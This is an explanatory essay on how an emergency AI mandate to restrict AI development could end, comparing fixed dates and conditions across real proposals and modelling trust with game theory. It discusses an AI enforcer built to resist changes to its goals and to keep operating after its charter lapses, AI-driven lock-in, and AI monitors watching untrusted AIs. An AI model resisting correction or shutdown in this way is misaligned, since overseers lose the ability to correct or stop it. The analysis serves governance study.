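# Fixed-date versus condition-based termination of an emergency AI mandate

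## What is an emergency AI mandate, and in what ways can it end?

An emergency AI mandate is temporary authority to restrict AI development worldwide, justified by an acute danger and enforced largely with AI systems. The holder could be a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system. No such mandate exists. The idea comes from people who expect AI far more capable than any human and doubt that ordinary regulation could keep everyone from building it too soon. Most of them want the authority to be temporary, so it needs a way to end. Under fixed-date termination, the restrictions lapse on a preset date unless someone extends them. Under condition-based termination, they last until someone judges that a stated condition has been met, such as solving the technical problem behind the emergency.

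### The danger and the act that would end it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than expert humans across all cognitive domains. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. In *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, MIRI's researchers instead count an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Whether a system with that ability would use it depends on alignment, the work of shaping an AI system's goals to be compatible with human interests. Barnett and Scher argue that nobody can yet inspect the goals a system acquires in training, and that learning to shape them robustly may take decades.

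Developers produce the most capable systems in very large training runs, which they measure by training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the chips perform. Compute is convenient to restrict because it requires specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers. The proposed agreement between the United States and China described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. About 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ by 2025, so the cap would be at least ten times lower than the compute leading companies were already using. Such a cap slows progress without stopping it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems developers can train under it.

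The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. In a 2017 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that humanity would need a "stable period" to choose a good long-run future without haste, and that the acute risk period would have to end first. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was with technology developed using a "minimal aligned AGI", an artificial general intelligence with only the capabilities the job requires. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry, uses the term more broadly, to cover all the time in which anyone can destroy civilization, including by nuclear war, until humanity has spread across the stars. An emergency mandate that used this broader definition could continue for centuries after alignment was solved.

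Researchers call an act that would end the danger a pivotal act. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, they once applied "pivotal" to catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they used it only for good events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. The entry gives the example of an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. This wouldn't solve alignment, but it would give people an enormous amount of time to solve it. Stopping every other dangerous project would be a more direct way to gain time. Whoever controls an AI system that can stop those projects and keep them stopped effectively holds an emergency AI mandate.

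### Enforcement by treaty and enforcement by AI

States could impose the same cap by treaty, and most of the literature on ending AI restrictions is about treaties. But Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending such an agreement "has received little attention" because early work focused on the restrictions themselves. He assumes that the NATO members and China have signed, that none can shut down another's AI development, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

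The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, lets a party withdraw from such a treaty if the treaty's text provides for it or all the parties consent. If the text is silent, a party generally has no right to withdraw, though there are exceptions, such as when the nature of the treaty implies that right. AI agreements may make withdrawal harder. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, from the same MIRI draft, gives the treaty unlimited duration and lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After it has left, the remaining parties may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation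 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's team, explains that one withdrawal could lead other countries to race too.

An AI-enforced mandate may leave those it restrains with no way out. Barnett and Scher describe, and reject as reckless, a plan in which the United States builds aligned superintelligence first, uses the advantage to quash competing projects, and perhaps forces other nations into an American-led regime. Those nations would have signed no agreement from which they could give notice of withdrawal. The regime might not weaken with time, either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years. Human regimes have usually ended through death, defection, exhaustion or a change of mind, and such an enforcer would be much less vulnerable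 to these.

Some cases fall in between. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey their principals except where an order would breach a treaty. The AI does part of the enforcing, but the obligation still comes from an agreement, and states that dissolved the agreement would presumably also release the agents from that obligation.

This difference makes treaties a poorer guide to how a mandate holder would behave than to how drafters write end dates, reviews and extensions. Governments negotiate treaty extensions knowing that the other side could walk out.

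### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The earliest explicit case of a mandate with an end date is the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This system, somewhat more intelligent than humans, would protect people from their own technology while they worked out a good way to reach the Singularity, the upheaval he expected from vastly superhuman AI. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a massive force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings.

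The AI's built-in goals included preventing any technology that threatened its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its instructions. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

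Goertzel called the 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and said he chose the figure for convenience of discussion. He had no idea what would happen afterwards, and said that this was the whole point, because after two centuries of protected research people would know far better what was possible. If they still had not solved the hard problems, they could relaunch the nanny for another couple of hundred years, or with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. If they solved everything in year 20, they would have to wait another 180 years, but this did not trouble him, because he expected life under a working nanny to be pleasant. He replied "Oops" to the possibility, which he raised himself, that somebody would notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

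A year later, Goertzel left the date out of the abstract of his journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The article describes a nanny that would delay the Singularity either "eternally" or until humanity better understands how to bring it about. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg accordingly list three possible endings in *Nanny AI*: a predetermined time, predetermined conditions, or never. Goertzel gave little argument for choosing one over the others.

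Readers found a problem with the exit clause within days. In the comments on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about the proposal, a user called jimrandomh asked how the nanny could suppress threatening technologies and also hand over to a better AI. The better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and preparing it would require research and prototypes. Carl Shulman replied that the ban probably covered only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That resolves the contradiction, but whoever authorizes the work then controls whether the mandate can ever end. Any mandate that broadly restricts AI research faces this problem, since it may block the work that would make it unnecessary.

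TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully aligned AI. If that is right, a mandate that lasts "until alignment is solved" would be close to ending on the day it began. MIRI's 2017 scheme avoids this problem by treating alignment as a matter of degree. A system that safely performs a small set of engineering tasks has to come first, and "the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" can wait for the stable period. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin goes further and looks for the simplest AI that could monitor the world as a temporary measure, because he considers Goertzel's version too intelligent to control easily. An exit condition that mentions alignment therefore has to specify how much alignment it requires, since the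 amount needed to run the enforcer already exists when the mandate begins.

### Trigger, judge, default rule and standard of proof

Any termination rule involves four choices, including the ones its drafters never discuss.

The trigger is what ends the restrictions. It can be a date, a state of the world, or some mixture. Goertzel's clause is a mixture, perhaps by accident, because it sets a deadline for handing over to an AI that may not exist by then. Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends an agreement for good, from a relaxation condition, which loosens it by one step, such as by raising the cap on training compute. Enough steps amount to termination, because a high enough cap restricts no one. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, meaning that everyone can tell when it has arrived but can learn little about the risk from its arrival.

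Someone must judge whether the trigger for ending the mandate has occurred. A calendar date requires almost no judgment, but a condition such as "alignment is solved" depends almost entirely on the judge, who might be the mandate holder, a panel of scientists, the restrained states or an AI system. In MIRI's proposed agreement, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs by unanimous consensus.

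The default rule determines whether the restrictions lapse or continue if nobody makes a decision. Its effect depends heavily on the judge's decision procedure. If the judge is a two-member council that must be unanimous, either member can keep the restrictions in force indefinitely when they continue by default, or end them by refusing an extension when they lapse by default. MIRI's agreement contains both defaults. The agreement as a whole has no expiry date, but an emergency change to a key threshold by the head of its technical body lasts at most thirty days unless the council approves it.

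A mandate that lapses by default offers weaker protection than it seems to, as Richard Kennaway observed in the thread under Althaus's post. Britain's present income tax began in 1842 as a temporary measure. It expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

The remaining choice is the standard of proof, which covers how sure the judge must be and which side must prove its case. Barnett and Scher want a halt to last until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which puts the burden on those who want to resume. A charter could instead require the mandate holder to show periodically that the danger persists. Inconclusive evidence would then end the restrictions, whereas under Barnett and Scher's standard it would leave them in place.

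### Premature exit and overstay

A rule can fail by ending the restrictions while the danger remains (premature exit) or by keeping them after the danger has passed (overstay). Goertzel's fixed term of 200 years would produce an overstay of 180 years if researchers succeeded in year 20, and a premature exit if they had still not succeeded by year 200 and the nanny stepped down on schedule.

"The danger remains" should be taken to mean that the world would not stay safe if the restrictions were lifted. While a mandate works, nobody builds dangerous AI and the world looks safe, so the judge can learn little about this from quiet years under the cap. Finke similarly argues that the absence of AI accidents under an agreement is weak evidence that unrestricted development would be safe.

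A small calculation shows why many writers on AI risk lean towards long restrictions. Let *p* be the probability that the danger remains, *L* the loss from a premature exit, and *D* the loss from one more year of needless restriction, chiefly the forgone benefits of AI. Ending now has an expected cost of *pL*, and waiting a year costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Ending is the better choice only if

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*).

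If a premature exit is 999 times as bad as a wasted year, the judge should end the mandate only once *p* has fallen below one in a thousand. (Compute overhang, the unused computing power and know-how that may pile up during a halt, could make *L* larger still.)

The calculation assumes that the harm from overstay accumulates year by year and that people can stop it whenever they notice. This is reasonable for a treaty with a working withdrawal clause, but doubtful for a mandate holder that might use the extra year to make itself impossible to remove. In that case, *D* includes a chance of permanent loss and the threshold changes. Barnett and Scher count authoritarian lock-in among the catastrophes to avoid. They rate their preferred option, an internationally agreed halt, low on the risks of lost control, misuse and war but "mid" on lock-in, and they rate the American national project "high"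 on lock-in.

### An example mandate

Suppose a coalition of states runs an AI system that, from year 0, detects and blocks every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere in the world. The coalition's charter could contain one of three exit clauses. In version A, the cap ends in year 10. In version B, it ends when a judge finds that alignment is solved. In version C, it ends when a judge finds that a successor institution is ready to govern AI after the coalition gives up its emergency authority.

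| Version | Who must act for the restrictions to end | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A: year 10 | Nobody; those who want more time must act to extend | The cap lapses in year 10, even if the danger remains |
| B: alignment solved | Researchers must solve it, and the judge must declare it solved | The cap continues, even if the danger has passed |
| C: successor ready | Founders must build the institution, and the judge must declare it ready | The cap continues, even if alignment is solved |

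Suppose the coalition's members cannot agree in year 10 whether the best alignment methods work. Under A, the cap ends anyway, and anyone with enough chips may train anything. Under B, the cap stays for as long as some members doubt the methods. C can end the mandate too late or too early. If researchers solve alignment in year 4 but governments still disagree about seats in the new institution, the cap stays after it is no longer needed. If the institution opens in year 6 with alignment unsolved, the emergency authority ends and the institution must manage the danger.

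Whether the "nobody" in the first row is accurate also depends on engineering. When a treaty expires, the legal duty ends and governments can call their inspectors home. But an AI enforcer still has its surveillance and instructions after its charter expires, and it will keep blocking training runs unless its builders made it stop on that date or someone can switch it off. Goertzel included the 200-year limit in the nanny's original goals. He also strongly wanted it to resist changes to those goals, so nobody could have counted on adding a limit later.

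## When do actual AI proposals say the restrictions should end?

Few real proposals have an exit clause as definite as the three in the example charter. They usually describe the restriction in detail and its ending in a sentence or two. In nearly all of them, states or companies do the enforcing, and none is a complete emergency AI mandate. A coalition writing a charter in a hurry might well copy its exit clause from one of these texts, but it couldn't assume that an AI enforcer would stop as easily as a company that had promised to wait six weeks.

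### Proposals with a date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This seems to be a condition for resuming, but they named nobody to judge whether it had been met. The laboratories kept training, so nobody had to decide whether a pause could end automatically after six months or only once someone judged that the condition had been met.

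The campaign group ControlAI chose a much longer period in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan's first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years to give governments time to build institutions that can manage it.

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The date has very little effect on when Plan A's restrictions would end, although the plan appears to set a restart date.

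In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains what follows in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. The two governments move almost all AI chips into data centres that each can audit. From the early 2030s, they let companies train stronger systems under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising it when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Because these AIs may not be trustworthy, they work in sealed data centres, where other AIs watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

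This pause ends after two judgments, one by humans and one by AIs. Once humans are, in Alexander's words, "very certain that AIs are fully aligned", they give the AIs the final say over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes nuclear weapons, but keep control of ordinary policy. The AI Futures Project speculates that this handover could come around 2040. The AIs then decide when to build superintelligence. This is a higher bar, because they need an alignment method that provably works on systems far more capable than themselves. In the scenario they go ahead soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow" and that he would let them wait until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

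Plan A is therefore condition-based, and 2040 is an illustrative date. Alexander writes that "we" make the first judgment, presumably meaning the two governments, and the AIs themselves make the second. A mistake in the first would be very hard to correct, because a misaligned system that had passed the test would already control the missiles and would then decide when the world was ready for superintelligence.

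The pause need not end in 2040, and may continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. This is a real possibility. In their write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe alignment as probably solvable, but probably not in time. People would forgo fewer benefits in each extra year than under a strict compute cap, because the pause begins only when AIs can already do the work of top experts. In the terms of the earlier calculation, *D* is smaller, so the judge should wait for stronger evidence before ending the pause.

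### Proposals with a condition

In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the prohibition to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They did not specify who would measure either one. Governments could poll AI researchers and hold referendums, but they would have to decide which researchers to ask and how large a majority counts as broad. The signatories also did not commit to ending the prohibition once both conditions are met.

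MIRI's team wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show how such a prohibition could work in practice. They suggest that conditions for lifting it might include:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
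- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power or instability between states. The list combines versions B and C of the example charter, since it requires both a technical solution and an institution to use it. It also effectively sets a minimum term, because it requires a years-long record.

These conditions appear only in the team's explanation, not in the draft's articles on revision and duration. Under those articles, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus for any reason. Other states may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The council must also hold a review conference every three years, but the restrictions stay in force whatever the conference concludes. Because the draft gives the council no criteria for ending the restrictions, it could lift the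 cap with none of the four conditions met or keep it with all four met.

A related draft gives the decision to a different body, and a small difference in the voting rule makes its restrictions much easier to loosen. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. When the head of the technical body proposes a change to the limits, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus, then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Because the quorum is ten, six members could raise the cap on training compute even if the United States and China both voted against it.

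In an earlier article for *Time*, in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs and gave no condition for ending it. He wanted governments to lower the cap on training compute over the years to make up for better algorithms. An indefinite moratorium isn't necessarily permanent, and the staged plan attached to MIRI's draft agreement ends with the "safe implementation of superintelligence", after the world has solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

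### Anthropic's waits and pauses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects all of these halts, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want to slow development, and he uses both dates and conditions to do so.

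Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Training therefore starts in January unless the company extends the delay.

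The company that wants the model also judges whether it may begin, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much the delay restrains it. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if so, an insider would blow the whistle.

Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models has no end date. It lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful uses, which it found were below the standard for more capable models. Anthropic sets this standard too, but here the default is the opposite, because the models stay unreleased until someone decides that the filters are good enough.

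Amodei prefers fixed waits for another danger, that each AI model will speed up the building of the next until humans no longer understand the process. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop future ones. He proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities, and let a qualified agency increase it substantially. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, which would take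 that decision away from the companies.

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later; automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
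| 60 to 90 day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, respectively |

The six-week delay gains so little because it holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates its effect. The waits would apply to every new AI model. The estimates for the longest wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and all of these numbers are very uncertain. Even so, they give anyone drafting a mandate reason to worry that a restriction can run for its full term and barely delay the danger.

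Lifland likes the waiting periods and would make them longer. He is less keen on Amodei's plan to block models until their safety catches up, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, and a cap on computing power requires fewer of them.

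### Pauses that end because of a rival

Some proposed pauses would end whether or not alignment had been solved. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback in case governments fail to agree on a global halt. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest less careful company lasted. They would use the time to study alignment with very advanced AIs, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before the rival overtook them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for those circumstances.

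Lifland's advice to the United States also includes an exit of this kind. He recommends that it pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, even though the danger would then be at its height.

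Permanent treaties are open to the same pressure. MIRI's team concedes that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. An AI enforcer would remove this reason for leaving early only if it stopped every project. If it could miss one, any suspicion of a breakout would give the mandate holder a motive to exempt itself.

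### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

| Proposal | What ends the restriction | Who judges | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 open letter | At least six months, then perhaps confidence in safety | Nobody named | Unclear |
| *A Narrow Path*, first phase | 20 years | Nobody needed for the date | The 20 years run out |
| Plan A | Aligned AIs, then a proven method for superintelligence | Unnamed humans, then the AIs | The pause continues |
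| Statement on Superintelligence | At the earliest, scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | The prohibition continues |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Suggested conditions, none binding on the judge | Executive Council, by consensus | The restrictions continue |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Nothing stated | Nobody named | The moratorium continues |
| Anthropic's training delay | January at the earliest | Anthropic | Training starts |
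| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days for each model | Nobody needed | The wait ends |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days for each model | An agency, which may lengthen it | The wait ends |
| Anthropic's release pause | Better misuse filters | Anthropic | The pause continues |
| Alexander's fallback | A rival about to overtake | The pausing companies | The rival overtakes them |

Restrictions that last days or weeks mostly lapse by default, while those that could last decades mostly continue by default. This makes sense if ending too early is worse than ending too late, but it leaves the longest restrictions with the weakest guarantee of ending. Two of the most ambitious proposals, the Statement and Yudkowsky's moratorium, don't specify who would decide whether the conditions for ending have been met. That omission is tolerable in a petition, because a legislature would have to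 settle the question before anything took effect. In the charter of an AI-enforced mandate, the same omission would leave the decision to whoever could switch off the enforcing AI.

### Should the restrictions ever end?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI (not the Peter Barnett of Barnett and Scher), objected to halts with no expiry date. He thought an indefinite pause was somewhat plausible, and that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length made it more likely. He considered an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one, and probably worse than none. He observed that moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. He also worried about the global authority needed to sustain an indefinite pause.

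MIRI's own figures partly support this last worry. The team estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If research continued at this pace for ten years, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, since 3¹⁰ is roughly 59,000. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which the team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so it wants to restrict the research too. An indefinite halt tends to expand to cover either more machines or more kinds of research. The team accepts that its plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but argues that the present course, in which a handful of people might control the first superintelligence, is riskier.

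Alexander takes a position between Barnett's and an open-ended ban. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and he supports Plan A because it works toward a further goal. He argues that as a halt goes on, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from dangers AI might have protected people against, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, rises, so at some point the halt has lasted too long. On this view, a halt is worthwhile only if people use it to prepare for lifting it.

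Others would keep the restrictions for good. The protest group Stop AI has demanded a permanent ban on general-purpose AI models, and in *Against SURA* Alexander mentions the option of "fortifying" a pause so that it can last indefinitely. Proof that superintelligence was aligned would not satisfy people who simply don't want it to exist. They can still sign the Statement on Superintelligence, because it demands public buy-in, which a population could refuse even after scientists had agreed that the technology was safe. Its signatories can therefore disagree about whether the prohibition should ever end.

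## What does a fixed end date offer to those who are restrained?

A state under someone else's emergency AI mandate will decide whether to comply based partly on how long it expects the restrictions to last. The mandate holder may intend to give up its authority once the danger has passed. But the restrained state has to choose before it can find out whether it does, and by the time it finds out, it may be too weak to object.

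### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to keep a bargain in the future. It may sincerely offer its neighbour a fair share for ever, but nothing will stop it from taking more once it is strong enough, and the neighbour can foresee this.

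Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 unit a year. Both value each year at 95 percent of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 20 units today. The winner of a war would get everything, but the declining state would lose 1 unit by fighting, even if it won. This year each side has an even chance of winning, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 90 percent.

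If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 20 minus the cost of the war, or 9. If it waits, it can get at most the whole unit this year. From next year, the rising state can demand up to 0.95 units a year before the declining state would rather fight. That leaves the declining state 0.05 a year, worth a total of 0.95 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.95, so the declining state attacks. An even split for ever would have been worth 10 to each side, which is better than war for both, but the rising state cannot guarantee it.

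Fearon's general condition for such an attack is

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and *δ* is the weight on next year (0.95 here). In the example the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.0025. Neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

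In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. An AI-enforced mandate would be such a shift, because its holder could still use a powerful technology and no one else could. The incentive to resist would be strongest just before the AI began enforcing the mandate.

Researchers disagree about whether this would lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt this: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both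 the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They add that a government might still take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Restrained states can also resist in ways that would harm them less than war, such as hiding chips or refusing inspectors. I would expect them to do this long before going to war, since the condition above is easier to meet when *c* is small.

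### Reassurance by costly signals

A holder that means to leave could try to prove it, but a promise alone is weak evidence, because a holder that meant to stay would make the same promise. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation.

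The model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. In the second round, a benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a player who cooperates, while a hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. A player who is exploited gets −1, and if neither cooperates both get 0. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by *α*, the stakes of the first round relative to the second.

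Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, and expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones not to. A hostile player can exploit its opponent at once, which is worth 0.4*α*, or cooperate to win trust and exploit it in the second round, which is worth 0.4 − 0.6*α*. It attacks at once only if *α* is at least 0.4. A benign player gets 0.4 − 0.4*α* from cooperating and 0.2*α* from refusing, so it cooperates only if *α* is at most about 0.67. When *α* is between 0.4 and 0.67, cooperating in the first round therefore proves that a player is benign. When *α* is below 0.4, the first round matters less, and a hostile player has reason to cooperate at first and wait for the larger gain in the second.

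Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts, but benign pairs cooperated much less often than predicted. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in theory players can overcome it by starting with smaller stakes. Laboratory subjects aren't governments, but a government facing a worldwide AI enforcer is unlikely to start with more trust than they did.

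### What the date adds

With a fixed end date, a restrained government knows the most it can lose if the mandate holder keeps its word, because anyone can tell when the date has passed. Treaty negotiators who insisted on limited terms wanted similar protection. Powell notes that states sometimes fight because deterring a threat indefinitely would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate it. A threat that is due to end in ten years gives them less reason to fight.

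A date also helps the restrained states act together. Under a mandate that lasts until alignment is solved, a holder that wants to stay can always point to another unsolved problem. Each restrained state may lose patience at a different time, and one that protests alone is easy to punish. If the charter ends in year 10 and the holder stays, they all see the breach at the same time, and each knows that the others have seen it. They can agree beforehand to respond by expelling the holder's inspectors or cutting the power to its data centres. This advantage mostly disappears if the charter lets the holder extend its own term, because a valid extension isn't a breach.

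### How much is a ten-year limit worth?

In version A of the example charter, the cap ends in year 10. If a restrained state loses 1 unit a year until then and discounts continuously at 5 percent a year, a unit lost *t* years from now counts as *e*^(−0.05*t*) units today.

| Rule | Calculation | Cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, honoured | (1 − *e*^(−0.5)) / 0.05 | 7.9 |
| Open-ended, with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending | 1 / (0.05 + 0.05) | 10 |
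| Permanent | 1 / 0.05 | 20 |

In the open-ended case, the chance that the cap is still in force after *t* years is also *e*^(−0.05*t*), so the two rates are added together.

Now suppose that a holder who does not leave on the fixed date never leaves, and let *q* be the probability the state assigns to the holder leaving on time. The fixed date then has an expected loss of 7.87*q* + 20(1 − *q*). This is below the open-ended rule's 10 only if 12.13*q* > 10, so *q* has to exceed about 0.82. A state that is only 75 percent sure the holder will leave on time should therefore prefer the open-ended rule.

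The required confidence is high partly because the calculation assumes the worst outcome if the holder misses the date. If the holder instead had a 5 percent chance of leaving each year after missing it, the figure for a broken date would fall from 20 to 13.9, and 65 percent confidence would be enough.

The comparison also assumes that a holder under the open-ended rule will always leave when the condition is met, yet a holder willing to ignore a date would probably ignore a condition too. If the state applies the same *q* to both rules, the open-ended one has an expected loss of 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*), and the date is better at any *q* above zero. The 82 percent threshold therefore matters mainly when someone other than the holder judges the condition and the restrained state trusts that judge.

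At this discount rate, any term over about 14 years is worse for those restrained than the open-ended rule, even if the holder is certain to honour it. The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* would mean a loss of 12.6, and Goertzel's 200 years would mean a loss of 19.999, which is practically the same as for a permanent mandate. A five-year term would reduce the loss to 4.4 and require only 64 percent confidence that the holder will honour it, but it would give researchers half as long to solve alignment.

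### Would the holder really leave?

A fixed end date reassures those who are restrained only if the mandate's holder will be unwilling or unable to extend it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, a pledge restrains an aggressive government only if breaking it would harm that government at least as much as domination would benefit it. Voters may not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments may have little power left to punish them. By the time the pledge matters, the leaders may also have changed their minds or been replaced.

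Spending money to demonstrate good faith doesn't solve this. A restrained government and an aggressive one both want to avoid being attacked while they gain power, and the aggressive one has more to gain, so it will spend the same amount and wait. In Kydd's game this corresponds to a very small *α*. If the final prize is control of the world's AI, almost anything the holder could give up in the early years is worth far less than 40 percent of that prize. Nine years of obedience to the charter would therefore be weak evidence of what the holder will do in the tenth.

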